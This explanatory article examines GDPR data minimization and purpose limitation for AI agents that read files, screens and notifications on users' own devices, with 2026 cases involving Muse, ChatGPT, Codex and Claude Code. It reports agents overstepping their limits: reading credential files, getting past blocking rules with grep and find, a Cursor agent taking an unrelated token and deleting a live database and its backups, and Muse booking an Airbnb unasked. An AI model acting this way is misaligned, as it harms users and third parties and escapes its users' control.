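# Data minimization duties for AI agents that explore a user's own machine

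## What is a local AI agent, and what do data minimization and purpose limitation mean?

A local AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by reading files, running commands or viewing the screen on the user's own computer. Unlike a chatbot that answers from what the user types or pastes into it, a local agent can find material itself. If asked to fill in a rental application, for example, it can look through the Documents folder, open payslips and bank statements, and copy the figures into the form. It may also open unrelated files during the search, such as a hospital letter.

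Two principles of privacy law are relevant to such reading. Data minimization limits an organization to the personal data necessary for its purpose. Purpose limitation ties the use of data to the purpose for which the organization collected it. Both appear in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. The United Kingdom has its own version.

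### Products and their parts

People use agents to do things like book a restaurant, plan a trip or organize a full inbox, according to Scripps News' *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026). Many of these tasks need only online accounts, but several widely used agents can now also access the user's disk.

Muse, Meta's personal agent, first ran in the cloud. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that runs on a dedicated virtual machine, a software-defined computer in a data center, which also holds the data and credentials of every service the user connects. On September 18, 2026, days after the phone launch, Meta released a Mac version that works with files, notes, calendars and email on the Mac itself. *Meta Launches Muse on macOS to Take on Apple Intelligence* (Qureshi, 2026) lists tasks such as sorting folders, summarizing saved notes and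 chats, and completing half-filled forms from local documents. Users choose what Muse can access, and they can grant it Full Disk Access, the macOS permission that lets an app read nearly all of a user's data.

OpenAI's ChatGPT has moved in the same direction. *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Work* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company released ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks, in its desktop, mobile and web apps in July 2026. A month later, the Mac app gained the ability to read and search conversations and send messages in Apple's Messages app. The user approves each message before it is sent, according to iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026), and Muse likewise asks before it deletes files or sends messages. These prompts let the user control an agent's actions, but data minimization also covers what the agent reads before it acts.

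Coding agents do similar work for programmers. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, runs on the programmer's computer, reads and edits a software project's files, and runs commands to test its changes.

All of these products have similar parts. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, distinguishes between models, system guardrails, harnesses and tools in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). The harness, or agent software, is the program around the model that runs the model's tool calls, asks the user for permission and keeps records. The model cannot access the disk directly. It produces text, some of which consists of tool calls, which are requests for the agent software to do something such as list a folder or open a file.

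What the agent software can reach depends on the operating system. Apps in Apple's Mac App Store must run in a sandbox, an enforced limit on the files, programs and network addresses an app can reach. Tsai (2026), in *Meta AI for Mac and Muse*, quotes the technology writer John Gruber, who says the ChatGPT and Claude apps for Mac are not in that store because they do too many things the sandbox does not allow.

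### One file's path from disk to transcript

Suppose a tenant asks an agent to complete that rental application, and one of the files it opens is a payslip showing the tenant's name, address, salary and a deduction for union dues.

The payslip starts on the disk, in a folder that the agent software has permission to read. The model has no information about it yet, so its first tool call will probably be a request to list the folder, and the agent software returns the file names. Even file names can reveal a good deal about the person who made the folders. Sohail (2026), in *ChatGPT’s Mac App Update Made The AI Agent Provide An Entire List*, reported that a Mac user was alarmed in July 2026 when the ChatGPT app produced a list of local files and directory paths, which the user said they had not permitted.

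The model picks the payslip from the file names and issues a second tool call to open it. The agent software reads the file and adds its contents to the context window, which holds all the text and images that the model can consider at one time. Often the software adds the whole page, so the context window now includes the union dues, although the form needed only the salary. An agent may repeat this cycle many times for a single instruction. In one demonstration by the chip maker Intel, a run of about 20 minutes involved dozens of tool calls.

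The payslip usually leaves the computer at this point. Most commercial agents use models that run in data centers, so adding text to the context window means sending it there. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the documentation page for Claude Code, the program "runs locally" and sends "all user prompts and model outputs" over the network. File contents travel by the same route, because the result of a tool call has to reach the model before the model can use it. Encryption protects them from eavesdroppers on the way, but the provider's servers need readable text to run the model on. In the usual design the agent software also sends the earlier conversation again with each new request, payslip included. (Anthropic's separate stream of usage statistics contains no code or file paths, so switching it off does not stop the payslip from leaving.)

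Finally, what the agent reads is saved in the transcript, the record of the session's prompts, tool calls and results. Claude Code keeps transcripts on the user's own disk, in plain text, for 30 days by default, so that the user can resume a session. The provider may hold another copy, for a period that depends on the account type and settings. A payslip that was in one folder can therefore end up in two places on the laptop and a third at the provider.

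"On your machine" therefore usually describes where the files are, not where the model runs. Anthropic's *How Claude Science works with your data*, which covers an app for scientific work, says that history, files and memory stay on the user's computer, and that of these "only what the app sends to Claude reaches Anthropic." This is reassuring only if the app sends little, which depends on what the agent opens.

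Where an agent runs can differ even between versions of one product. The web version of Claude Code copies the project to a virtual machine that Anthropic manages and runs commands there, not on the user's computer. When Muse launched on the Mac, it was unclear whether its actions ran locally. Miranda (2026), in *Meta lleva su IA a tu Mac*, pointed out that Meta had described the cloud machine behind the phone app but not how the Mac version worked, and that the permission controls might work differently if actions ran locally.

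A few agents keep everything on the laptop. Intel has demonstrated a sales agent, built on Meta's Muse Glimmer model, that runs entirely on an Intel processor while signed contracts, pricing and customer data stay on the device. No provider receives the files, but privacy law still applies to the sales company's use of its customers' data.

### Personal data, processing, controller and processor

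The GDPR reaches so far because Article 4 defines its terms broadly. Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Even without a name, a person is identifiable if an identification number, location data or a combination of traits can single them out, directly or indirectly. The payslip qualifies, and so does a chat in which the tenant discusses a sister's operation. That chat is also personal data about the sister.

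Processing is any operation on personal data, automated or not. The examples in Article 4 include collection, storage, retrieval, consultation and erasure. Consultation is the important one for agents, because it means that merely looking at data counts as processing. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Principles of Data Protection* also treats consultation as processing when it says people should know that data about them are "collected, used, consulted, or otherwise processed". An agent that opens the hospital letter, finds nothing useful and moves on has still processed the letter, even if none of it appears in the finished form. This incidental exposure, in which an agent reads personal data that the task did not need and nobody sought, is the central problem with agents that explore a disk.

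A controller is the person or body that decides, alone or jointly with others, why and how to process personal data. A processor handles the data on a controller's behalf, as a payroll bureau does for an employer. The controller must follow the principles in Article 5 and be able to demonstrate compliance, a requirement that the University of Glasgow's *GDPR Principles* calls accountability. For an agent on a laptop, the controller might be the provider, the user's employer or, outside purely household activity, the user. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) lists the difficulty of assigning these roles as a novel risk of agentic AI.

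### The three principles

The wording below is from the EU regulation. The UK text contains the same principles, but Eduverse's *Principles relating to processing of personal data* warns that it adds provisions and differs in places.

**Purpose limitation**, in Article 5(1)(b), requires that personal data be "collected for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not processed further "in a manner that is incompatible with those purposes". The organization has to settle its purpose first and, according to the European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR*, indicate that purpose to individuals when it obtains their data. It may use the data for a new purpose if that purpose is compatible with the original one. Article 6(4) lists factors for judging compatibility, including the link between the two purposes, the context of collection, the sensitivity of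 the data and the consequences for the people concerned. Archiving in the public interest, research and statistics count as compatible if suitable safeguards are in place. For example, if a provider receives a payslip from a laptop so that its agent can fill in a rental form, it may not then use the salary to target loan advertisements at the tenant unless it has a new legal ground such as consent.

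**Data minimization**, in Article 5(1)(c), requires data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. For example, an agent looking for last month's payslip should not open the folder of medical letters beside it.

The word "adequate" means that an agent must also read enough. An agent that reads too little may enter last year's salary on a form, and a rule of reading as little as possible would not prevent that error. Because the test compares the data with the purpose, it is only as strict as the purpose is definite. If the purpose is "fill in this form", most of the disk is plainly irrelevant. If it is "help the user with whatever comes up", almost any file might be useful one day, which leaves little basis for judging what is necessary. The ICO lists two separate risks: organizations may set overly broad purposes to allow for open-ended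 tasks, and agents may process information beyond what their instructions require. The broad purpose is the more troublesome risk because it can make excessive reading look compliant.

**Storage limitation**, in Article 5(1)(e), allows an organization to keep data in a form that "permits identification of data subjects for no longer than is necessary" for its purposes, with longer periods for archiving, research and statistics. Once the tenant has submitted the rental form, a provider must delete its copy of the payslip, or remove every detail that could identify the tenant, unless it still needs the copy for another legitimate purpose.

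### Why a personal computer is a hard case

These principles are easiest to apply to a database that somebody designed. A clinic's appointment system has a field for date of birth because the clinic decided it needed one, and an auditor can ask what each field is for. Nobody plans the contents of a laptop this way. One disk may hold an employer's client list, a hospital scan, ten years of bank statements and letters that other people wrote in confidence, perhaps all in the same Downloads folder. Some of these files contain what the GDPR calls special categories of data, such as data about health, religion, political opinions and trade union membership, which organizations may process only under stricter conditions. Even a payslip can contain such data, because a deduction for union dues reveals union membership.

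Operating-system permissions do not follow these divisions. *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (Heer, 2026) reproduces an October 2026 notice to developers in which Apple objected that some apps were using Full Disk Access in ways that expose "files, mail, messages, and even browsing history" without users' full understanding. Apple describes the permission as a way for backup apps to work properly. Heer thinks this description is too narrow, having granted the permission to disk utilities, a design program and the Mac's Terminal. An agent filling in a form needs only two or three files, but it gets the same access as a backup program, which needs them all. The ICO lists connecting to databases that the task does not need as an example of poor implementation, but on a personal disk a single permission often covers both the files the task needs and those it does not.

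The files also predate the agent, and the user kept them for other reasons. The hospital letter was for an insurance claim, the client's contract was required for the job, and the friend's email was kept out of affection. How purpose limitation applies to these files depends on who collected the data. A provider that first receives the hospital letter through a tool call collects it, and sets its own purpose for it, at that moment. An employer that obtained the client's contract years ago already has a purpose on record, and must ask whether letting an agent read the contract is compatible with that purpose. The friend wrote only for the user and had no occasion to learn that anyone else might read the email.

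## How does an agent come to read files its task does not need?

An agent usually comes across files its task does not need while searching for one whose location it does not know. Listing folders, searching for words and opening likely files can each bring a hospital letter or a friend's email into the context window, even without a software fault or an attacker. Agents that watch the screen or run commands can also pick up unrelated material in other ways.

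### Why agents explore

People rarely tell an agent where to look. A request like "Get my tax papers together" names no files or folders to read or to avoid. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, point out that users seldom list what is off-limits, so the agent must infer it from context. They gave Claude Code pairs of harmless tasks that differed only in whether the prompt included a passage stating what the user had agreed to. The agent overstepped at a rate of 17.1% without the passage and never with it. That rate covers deleted and overwritten files as well as unwanted reading, so it does not measure how often agents read too much, but it suggests that they infer limits poorly when nobody states them.

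An agent may also read files it doesn't need while searching for the ones it does. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) examined how coding agents look for the files they need in a software project. Across 287 tasks, the agents reached none of the right files in 27% to 35% of cases. When they did reach one, it was typically at the second or third step, after they had looked at something else. An agent probably looks at more wrong files when searching a Downloads folder, which lacks the conventions software projects follow about where things go.

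Finally, reading more tends to help. *ContextBench* (2026) compared the code that agents retrieved with the lines that experienced programmers had marked as necessary for each of 1,136 programming tasks. The models favored covering all the relevant code over leaving out irrelevant code. Of five agents running on the same model, the one that solved the most tasks (51%) was also the least selective. On average, only about a fifth of the lines it retrieved were ones the programmers had marked. In a comparison of four models from 2025, the most selective one solved the fewest tasks. The relationship is loose, since the best of the four read a moderate amount and beat a model that covered slightly more of the marked lines. Still, a developer who tunes an agent only on the tasks it completes has little reason to make it read less. Unneeded reading wastes time and money in a code repository, and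 on a personal disk it may also take in someone's medical history.

### Folder listings, searches and whole files

A folder listing returns only names, but names can reveal private information. From "Biopsy results March.pdf" and "Letter to solicitor re custody.docx", an agent can infer a likely medical problem and a family dispute without opening either file. A listing that includes subfolders can return thousands of names at once.

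Tools that hide files from an agent do not always hide their names. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. One report concerns Cline, a coding agent that lets users list files to ignore. Cline sent the model the paths of all the ignored files, each marked with a padlock symbol. Conversely, according to Docker's documentation for its own agent software, listings and searches leave out files excluded by a project's `.gitignore` list, but the file-reading tool will still open them.

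A content search exposes more than a listing does, because a program such as `grep` looks through every file in a folder and returns each line that contains the search term. A search for "salary" may find the payslip, but also an email in which a friend complains about her salary and a draft grievance against a manager. Lines from all of these files enter the agent's context window even though it has not opened them. Rules that block named files can fail to stop such a search. In another of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, `find` and `grep` commands got around a user's blocking rules in Claude Code because the commands did not contain the blocked file's name.

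Once a file looks promising, the agent usually reads all of it or a long stretch. Qin and Xie also marked the useful passage within each file, which took up a median of 4.7% of the text. Personal documents can contain just as little that the task needs. An agent that opens a bank statement for the closing balance also receives a month of pharmacy purchases, donations and transfers to named people.

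### An invented example: papers for a mortgage

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to collect the papers for a mortgage application. The lender needs 9 files, including payslips, bank statements and a tax return. The agent searches the whole disk for words such as "salary" and "statement" and gets back lines from 60 files, including all 9. It then opens 25 of the 60, including the 9 the lender needs. In a second run, the user names two folders, and the agent opens 11 files.

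| What the count covers | Files | Needed | Not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole disk, files with lines in the search results | 60 | 9 | 51 (85%) |
| Whole disk, files opened | 25 | 9 | 16 (64%) |
| Two named folders, files opened | 11 | 9 | 2 (18%) |

The first row measures how widely the search spread, but it counts one line from a letter the same as the whole letter. The second row counts only whole documents, so it leaves out the 35 files from which the agent received lines without opening them. A log of only file openings would therefore show 16 unneeded files, although the model had received text from 51.

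None of the rows measures sensitivity. The 16 surplus files in the first run might be old utility bills, while the 2 in the second might be a psychiatric report and a separation agreement. The second run might still be the worse intrusion despite its better percentage. Qu and colleagues account for sensitivity by counting unauthorized reading as overstepping only if it touches a location on a list drawn up in advance, such as the folder of keys for logging in to other machines or the history of typed commands. This suits a programmer's laptop, but it would not count reading a hospital letter in the Downloads folder.

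Calling a file "needed" is also a judgment made afterwards. If the disk holds two versions of the tax return, the agent may have to open both to learn which one is final, yet the draft would count as surplus in the table. Qin and Xie decline to use the share of surplus material as a main score because a file that nobody marked as needed may still have been useful.

The percentages also don't show whether the agent read enough. Both runs found all 9 files, but suppose one of them, a letter from a parent confirming a gift, had been outside the two folders. The second run would then have opened 10 files, of which 2 (20%) were not needed. The percentage would barely change, but the application would be incomplete. Naming folders also requires the user to know where the papers are, and the user may have wanted the agent to work that out.

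### Screens, notifications and background records

Some agents read the screen instead of the disk. A screenshot captures everything visible, so an agent checking one figure in a spreadsheet may also receive the chat window beside it and the titles of open browser tabs. Accessibility tools, which operating systems provide so that screen readers can read text aloud to blind users, give an agent the text directly. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, needs both the Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions to see and operate Mac apps. OpenAI recommends in its documentation that people use the feature for "scoped tasks".

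Notifications can expose data that was not on the screen when the task began. If a message banner appears as the agent takes a screenshot, the message enters the context window with the rest of the image. The sender is a third party, and neither the user nor the agent chose when the message would appear. Silencing notifications beforehand would prevent this, but closing private windows would not.

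Other software collects material before the user has asked for anything. A coding tool may index a whole project in advance so that later searches run faster. OpenAI has built features that record activity on the Mac more broadly. The first, Chronicle, let Codex work out what was on the screen and fill in missing context, so the user didn't have to paste in an error message, according to Neowin. Computer History replaced it in August 2026. *OpenAI launches Computer History in ChatGPT for macOS* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the feature is off by default and records clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between apps. According to Kaspersky's *Dear diary*, it takes no screenshots but reads on-screen text through the accessibility features, and it stores the resulting stream in the ChatGPT app's protected area of the disk.

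Such a record stores information in case it is useful later, before there is a task to compare it with. When an agent opens a file during a task, someone can at least ask whether the task needed it.

### Commands that inherit permissions

Many agents can also run commands in a shell, the text interface that people and programs use to start other programs. A command normally gets the permissions of the program that started it. Wiesen writes that Codex "runs with the permissions of a real user by default" in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, OpenAI's account of the product's design. Unless a sandbox restricts them, the agent and every program it starts can open any file the user can.

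On a Mac, an agent can inherit access that the user granted for another reason. Heer, for example, had given Full Disk Access to Terminal, the Mac's shell app. An agent started from Terminal with that access could read the user's mail without a new permission request.

The operating system has no information about why a program reads a file, so it cannot determine whether the read is appropriate. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) illustrates this with a compiler, the program that turns source code into software a computer can run. At the file level, a compiler's read and an agent's read look identical. They differ only in their purpose and in where the contents go. An agent can also receive parts of a file it never opened through the compiler's error messages.

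An agent can have permission to read more than its developer says it will read. According to Fortune (2026), the ChatGPT plugin for Apple's Messages app requires Full Disk Access, but OpenAI says that ChatGPT reads messages only when a request calls for them, such as when the user wants one conversation summarized. Once the user has granted Full Disk Access, macOS does not enforce that narrower limit, so it depends on OpenAI's software.

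The July 2026 complaint about the ChatGPT Mac app arose from confusion about such permissions. According to Sohail, the user had installed an update, could not find their projects and asked ChatGPT where they were. (*ChatGPT MacOS Bug July 2026* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum, describes chats and projects missing from a version released on July 15.) ChatGPT replied with an exact path on the user's disk. The user had not given the app Full Disk Access, so they concluded that it was bypassing macOS's protections and indexing files, including hidden ones.

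Other Reddit users offered a less alarming explanation. One said that any Mac app outside a sandbox can see such paths, and that macOS asks for special permission only for certain folders, such as Documents, and for Full Disk Access. Another said that the new app's Work and Codex modes run commands on the computer, as if the user had typed `ls`, the command that lists a folder, into Terminal. Neither reply came from OpenAI, which had said a few days earlier that Work in the desktop app could use local files "with your permission" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

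The Reddit explanation is plausible and fits what the user saw. A path in an answer shows that the app had learned where something was, but doesn't show that it had indexed the disk. However, the explanation addresses only whether the app broke macOS's rules. When macOS doesn't ask for permission, an app can list a folder without the user deciding anything, and the user may reasonably say they never gave permission.

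### Coding agents and credential files

The best-documented cases involve credentials, probably because programmers notice when an agent prints a password and report it publicly. Zhong and colleagues attribute 50 of their 290 reports to a model that understood its task but went beyond its scope. In one, Claude Code searched the user's entire home folder, instead of the project, for a single database file. In another report, it displayed the full contents of three credential files, exposing at least eight tokens and passwords. Codex read a `.env` file, where programmers keep passwords and keys for their software, while exploring a project to fix a test. Most of the 290 reports are issues that users filed on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so they are evidence of how agents go wrong but not of how often.

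Users have tried to keep agents out of such files, with mixed results. eve.gd (2026), a blog post from April, describes instructing Claude Code to ignore the `.env` file, in the files it reads for guidance, and warns that the agent may read it and send it to Anthropic anyway. The Register's *Claude Code ignores ignore rules meant to block secrets* (2026) tested another method, listing the file in `.claudeignore`, which the model had recommended as a way to make Claude Code refuse to read it. When the journalists did this and asked Claude Code to read the file, it complied. Blocking rules in the program's settings file did work. The test shows that a user could follow the product's advice and wrongly believe the file was blocked. It does not show Claude Code seeking out secrets on its own, because the journalists asked for the file.

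Codex can deliberately read files outside the project folder by default, which one user disputed. In *Codex can read sensitive files outside the CWD without approval*, thomas34298 wrote that Codex usually declined a direct request for a private login key, but that nothing in its sandbox stopped it from reading one. The user had understood OpenAI's documentation to mean that Codex needed approval to work anywhere outside the project folder. By this user's account, the developers closed reports of the problem and suggested running Codex in a container or virtual machine, which would separate it from the rest of the computer. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states more precisely that Codex asks before it edits files outside the workspace or runs commands that need the network, but does not mention asking before reading.

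According to OpenAI's post by Wiesen, which *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026) dates to May 13, 2026, Codex can by default read files "almost anywhere" but write only in the project folder, and its commands have no internet access. Before the Windows sandbox existed, users had to approve nearly every command, including reads, or remove all restrictions. OpenAI rejected a stricter Windows mechanism because it suits apps that know in advance exactly what they need, and an agent given an open-ended task does not know this. The default limits make it harder for a command to damage files or send them to a stranger, but they do not stop file contents from reaching OpenAI, because the model runs in the cloud.

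Users who object to broad reading can be offered a fix that addresses only part of their objection, as happened with the Windows version of Codex. According to Gadget Hacks' *OpenAI Codex Windows Sandbox*, a user complained in February 2026 that Codex had given its sandbox accounts read access to `C:\Users`, the folder that holds every user's files. OpenAI replied that broad read access was unlikely to change soon and that people who objected could switch to an alternative sandbox mode. Wiesen explains that this mode runs commands under the user's own account, so no new accounts get access, but the agent can still read just as much.

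A later code change, *don't grant sandbox read access to ~/.ssh and a few other dirs*, excluded ten folders from the read access that Codex grants to its sandbox accounts. The stated reason was compatibility with a common login program, which reports a problem when other accounts can read its keys. The ten folders mostly hold developers' keys and settings, and they do not include Documents or Downloads.

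Reading an unrelated file can also give an agent the means to do damage. On April 24, 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent ran into a credential problem and, instead of stopping, searched unrelated files and found a token with broad permissions. It used the token to delete the company's live database and the backups stored with it. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* partly blames missing safeguards at Railway, the cloud provider that held the data. The deletion depended on both the agent finding the token and Railway accepting the command.

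## What did the 2026 reports about Meta's Muse show?

In November 2026, Reuters and two outside organizations confirmed that Meta's Muse agent could read messages from an app the user had not connected to it. Muse did this using device permissions from its initial setup. Two other accusations remain unresolved: that Muse read a columnist's messages on his Mac after he declined to share them, and that it sent users other people's bank balances.

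### Aten's report and Meta's replies

Jason Aten, a columnist at the business magazine *Inc.*, made the first accusation in September 2026, within days of the Mac version's release. He had been using Apple's Messages app to discuss the new iPhones with Stephen Robles, his podcast co-host. Moments later, Muse sent him a notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column and offering to research it. It also flagged a message from his editor about having a column ready for Monday. Aten had not asked for any of this. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* quotes him as writing, "I never gave it permission to read my messages." He remembered choosing not to give it access.

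When Aten asked Muse how it knew about the conversation, it answered that it had been watching his notifications. *Meta's New Muse AI Agent May Be the Creepiest Ever Released* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Muse apologized but did not make clear how it was doing this. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs then said publicly that Muse had not scanned Aten's notifications. He said Muse syncs data from Messages if the user allows it and asks for Full Disk Access to find files. He implied that Aten must have turned these permissions on, but Aten insisted that he had not.

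The agent's explanation is weak evidence either way, because a model's answer about its own actions is generated text that may not match the agent software's records. Singleton's account is better evidence of how Meta designed the product, but it does not establish what happened on Aten's computer.

Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, later gave a more exact reply. According to Heer, Stone said Muse can read messages on a Mac only if the user grants Full Disk Access and also turns on the Messages connector, a setting in Muse itself. Aten replied in a second column that he "had explicitly declined to connect Messages" but later found the connector enabled in Muse's settings.

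Different companies enforce these two conditions. Apple's operating system controls Full Disk Access, which any programmer with a Mac can test. Meta's software controls the connector, and outsiders have to rely largely on Meta's description of it.

### Tests on other Macs

Manton Reece, who develops the blogging service Micro.blog, tested whether macOS would stop an app that runs outside a sandbox, as Muse does, from reading a user's messages. He added code to his own unsandboxed Mac app that tried to open the Messages database on his computer. Reece (2026) reports in *Muse privacy and trust* that macOS blocked the attempt and does so for any app without Full Disk Access.

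Reece then tested whether a prototype app without Full Disk Access could read the database by controlling another app that has it, such as Terminal. macOS displayed a prompt asking him to confirm that the prototype could control Terminal. Reece thinks Aten would have noticed such a prompt.

Jeff Johnson, a Mac developer, was as confused as Heer by the circumstances Aten described and tried to reproduce them. He concluded that if Muse had uploaded the Messages database, "then Aten granted Full Disk Access to Muse at some point", and he saw no other plausible explanation.

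These results make it unlikely that Muse secretly opened the database on a Mac where it had never had Full Disk Access, but they do not rule out every fault in macOS. In April 2026, The Eclectic Light Company, a website about Macs, described how to reach the contents of protected folders even when the privacy settings show access as denied. The article does not concern Muse or the Messages database, but it suggests that the settings screen may not show everything an app can read.

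The tests also don't show that Aten agreed to share his messages. Apple defines Full Disk Access to include Messages data, so a user who grants it to let Muse find a document also removes the operating system's protection for the Messages database. After that, the connector setting is what keeps Muse from reading the messages. Aten could have granted Full Disk Access and still be right that he declined the connector.

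### What remains unexplained about the Mac messages

The order of events is unclear. Heer infers from the second column that Aten turned Full Disk Access on and later off, although Aten does not say so explicitly, and that Muse could still read Messages data afterward. If so, Heer writes, macOS may have a security problem. A more ordinary explanation is that Muse was still using a copy of the messages it had synced while it had access. But an old copy could not explain the first notification, which came moments after the conversation, so Muse must have had some access at that time.

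It is also unclear how the connector was turned on. Aten may have misremembered his choice or pressed the wrong button, or Muse's software may have enabled the setting without his agreement. Reece's and Johnson's tests provide no evidence about which of these happened.

Muse might also have read the messages from the screen, though there is no direct evidence that it did. Two months later, Reuters found that Muse could obtain Signal messages on a Mac through accessibility and screenshot tools, which do not use the Messages database. Reece had tested only the database and the route through Terminal. It is unknown whether Muse had accessibility and screenshot permissions on Aten's Mac, and Meta's replies to Aten pointed to message syncing instead.

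Reece is "pretty confident" that Muse does not read the Messages database without permission, but he acknowledges that what went wrong is hard to reconstruct afterward. A complete transcript of the session would show whether Muse had queried the database, captured the screen or received the text in some other way.

### Complaints from Meta's own employees

On November 18, Reuters published *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), for which it reviewed more than two dozen internal Meta posts about undesired actions by Muse. Many of the posts came from a group where employees report problems to the team building the agent.

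One employee had been using Muse for weather and tide information for fishing. Muse told him, unprompted, that he had $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He wrote that he had never shared his bank account with Muse or discussed banking with it, and he feared that it was sending him someone else's details. Other employees received messages about a childcare request they had not made and orders they had not placed. *Meta's Muse read Signal messages and invented purchases, Reuters reports* (Constantin, 2026) describes another case in which Muse offered to message the seller of a coffee table. The employee said it was "not my conversation".

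Such messages could mean either that Muse mixed up accounts and disclosed one person's private data to another, or that the model invented the details, which would have misled the employees without revealing anyone's bank balance.

Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts told Reuters that many of the suspected account mix-ups were hallucinations, meaning that Muse had made things up, and that Meta had already addressed them. In early November, a member of Meta's Superintelligence team told the feedback group that Muse has built-in prompts meant to engage users between sessions, and that the agent appeared to be hallucinating in response. He wrote that the hallucinations tended to be about uncomfortable topics such as money and security, and that some users had received updates on their Bitcoin balances.

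This explanation is plausible. Language models readily produce exact figures, so a balance given to the cent is not evidence that the account exists. A model prompted to start a conversation when there is nothing to discuss may also invent something. But Roberts said "many", not all, and Reuters could not establish whether the balances and other sensitive details were real. Ma (2026), in *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees*, states that the out-of-context messages "were confirmed as hallucinations" but does not say who confirmed this. Meta could check this by comparing each message with the data Muse had received before sending it.

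The posts also can't show how often Muse misbehaves, because employees use the feedback group to report problems. People had downloaded the app more than 10 million times by then. A Meta spokesperson added that employees have different versions of Muse from the public, with some functions not available elsewhere.

One employee said Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Unlike the complaints about what Muse had read or invented, this one was about a failure to control an action. Muse could have made the same mistake even if it had read only what the booking required.

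### How Muse read Signal messages

The complaint with the strongest evidence concerned Signal, an encrypted messaging app. An employee using Muse on her personal phone received a reminder to answer a message from her sister. "I definitely did not grant it access to other apps," she wrote. A colleague who had had similar surprises replied that Muse had permission by default to read push notifications on Android phones.

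Reuters described her post to people at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a research non-profit concerned with the social effects of AI, and worked with them to repeat the access. Testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on several operating systems. On an Android phone and an Apple laptop, it did so without using Connector, Meta's tool for linking other apps to the agent.

| Device | How Muse obtained the text | What Meta says the user must do first |
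|---|---|---|
| Android phone | Permission to read push notifications | Opt in to notification access |
| Mac | Accessibility and screenshot tools | Allow accessibility and screen recording, then confirm in a settings screen |
| iPhone | The request failed | Not applicable |

The testers asked Muse for the messages, so their results show what it could reach, not how often it reads messages unprompted. Only the employee's account describes an unprompted reminder. That account is credible because the colleague identified a route by which Muse could have received the message, and the tests confirmed that the route worked. The tests also partly address Meta's point about employee versions, since staff at Signal and AI Now presumably used the public one.

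Muse accessed Signal text without having to break Signal's encryption. End-to-end encryption keeps a message unreadable between the sender's device and the recipient's, but the recipient's device then has to display readable text, often in a notification preview. Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026) makes this point and adds that the failure on the tested iPhone does not guarantee the same result on other versions.

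Roberts called the examples "isolated incidents" and said Muse can access other apps only through permissions users explicitly grant. Meta also said that Android's notification setting is not specific to Muse and that users must opt in to it. That conflicts with the employee's description of the access as on by default. The employee version may have differed, or users may have accepted the permission during setup without realizing what it covered. The second explanation fits better with Reuters' report that Muse used permissions from the initial setup in ways a user might not anticipate.

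### Changes to other companies' products

Apple changed macOS while Reuters was preparing its report. According to Bot Mutiny, Apple said that an update had restricted the accessibility route and added permissions aimed at agents. Paul says the change gave people more control over agents' use of data, and dates it to the week of the investigation. The Mac result therefore may not hold on an updated computer. Apple had already announced in October that it would tighten Full Disk Access, which Heer took to be a response to Aten's claim.

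Signal also changed its app two days after the investigation appeared. *Signal blocks Apple, Google AI screenshotting in response to 'existential threat'* (Starks, 2026) reports that the app now blocks Apple's and Google's operating systems by default from taking screenshots of messages for their assistants, Siri AI and Gemini Intelligence. Signal had taken similar steps against Microsoft the year before. The new screenshot block is not aimed at Muse and would not stop an agent from reading message text in Android notifications. To prevent that, a user would have to hide the text in notification previews or withdraw the agent's notification access.

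Some other companies refuse agents altogether. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let agents access customer accounts, and Amazon does not let Muse shop on its site. Blocking access protects the account, but an agent that can read a phone's notifications may still see a balance or purchase in an alert from the bank's app.

### Permission and purpose

Meta's replies to Aten and to Reuters are mostly about permission, which determines what an app can reach. But what the app should read depends on the purpose of the particular request, so even if the replies are entirely correct, they do not show that Muse needed the messages it read.

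If Aten did grant Full Disk Access and turn on the connector, as Meta's account implies, Muse could read his conversation with Robles, but nothing he had asked it to do required that. In the Signal tests, the testers asked for the messages, so Muse had a reason to read them, but nobody had connected Signal to it. The employee who got the reminder about her sister said she had neither asked for help with her messages nor knowingly given Muse access to them.

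Some users may want unprompted suggestions, such as a column idea drawn from a chat, and Landymore describes a "curated long-term memory" that Muse builds to make more of them. Meta could argue that such help is what Muse is for, but a purpose that broad would justify reading almost any message. Muse requests Full Disk Access to help with finding files, and users who want suggestions could choose them separately.

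Meta promised narrower access when it introduced Muse. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that users could limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time. A component called Sentinel would decide whether to allow an action, block it or ask the user. These limits suit services the user connects deliberately. They restrict access much less if text from other apps arrives through notifications or the screen, because one device permission can cover many apps and lasts beyond the request that prompted it.

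More frequent prompts would not necessarily solve this. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action may start approving requests reflexively. Meta therefore designed Muse to ask about sensitive actions and proceed with lower-risk tasks the user has already authorized. The concern is reasonable, but this design makes the initial authorization more important. A user who lets Muse read notifications so it can report a delivery has not obviously agreed to let it read a sister's private message.

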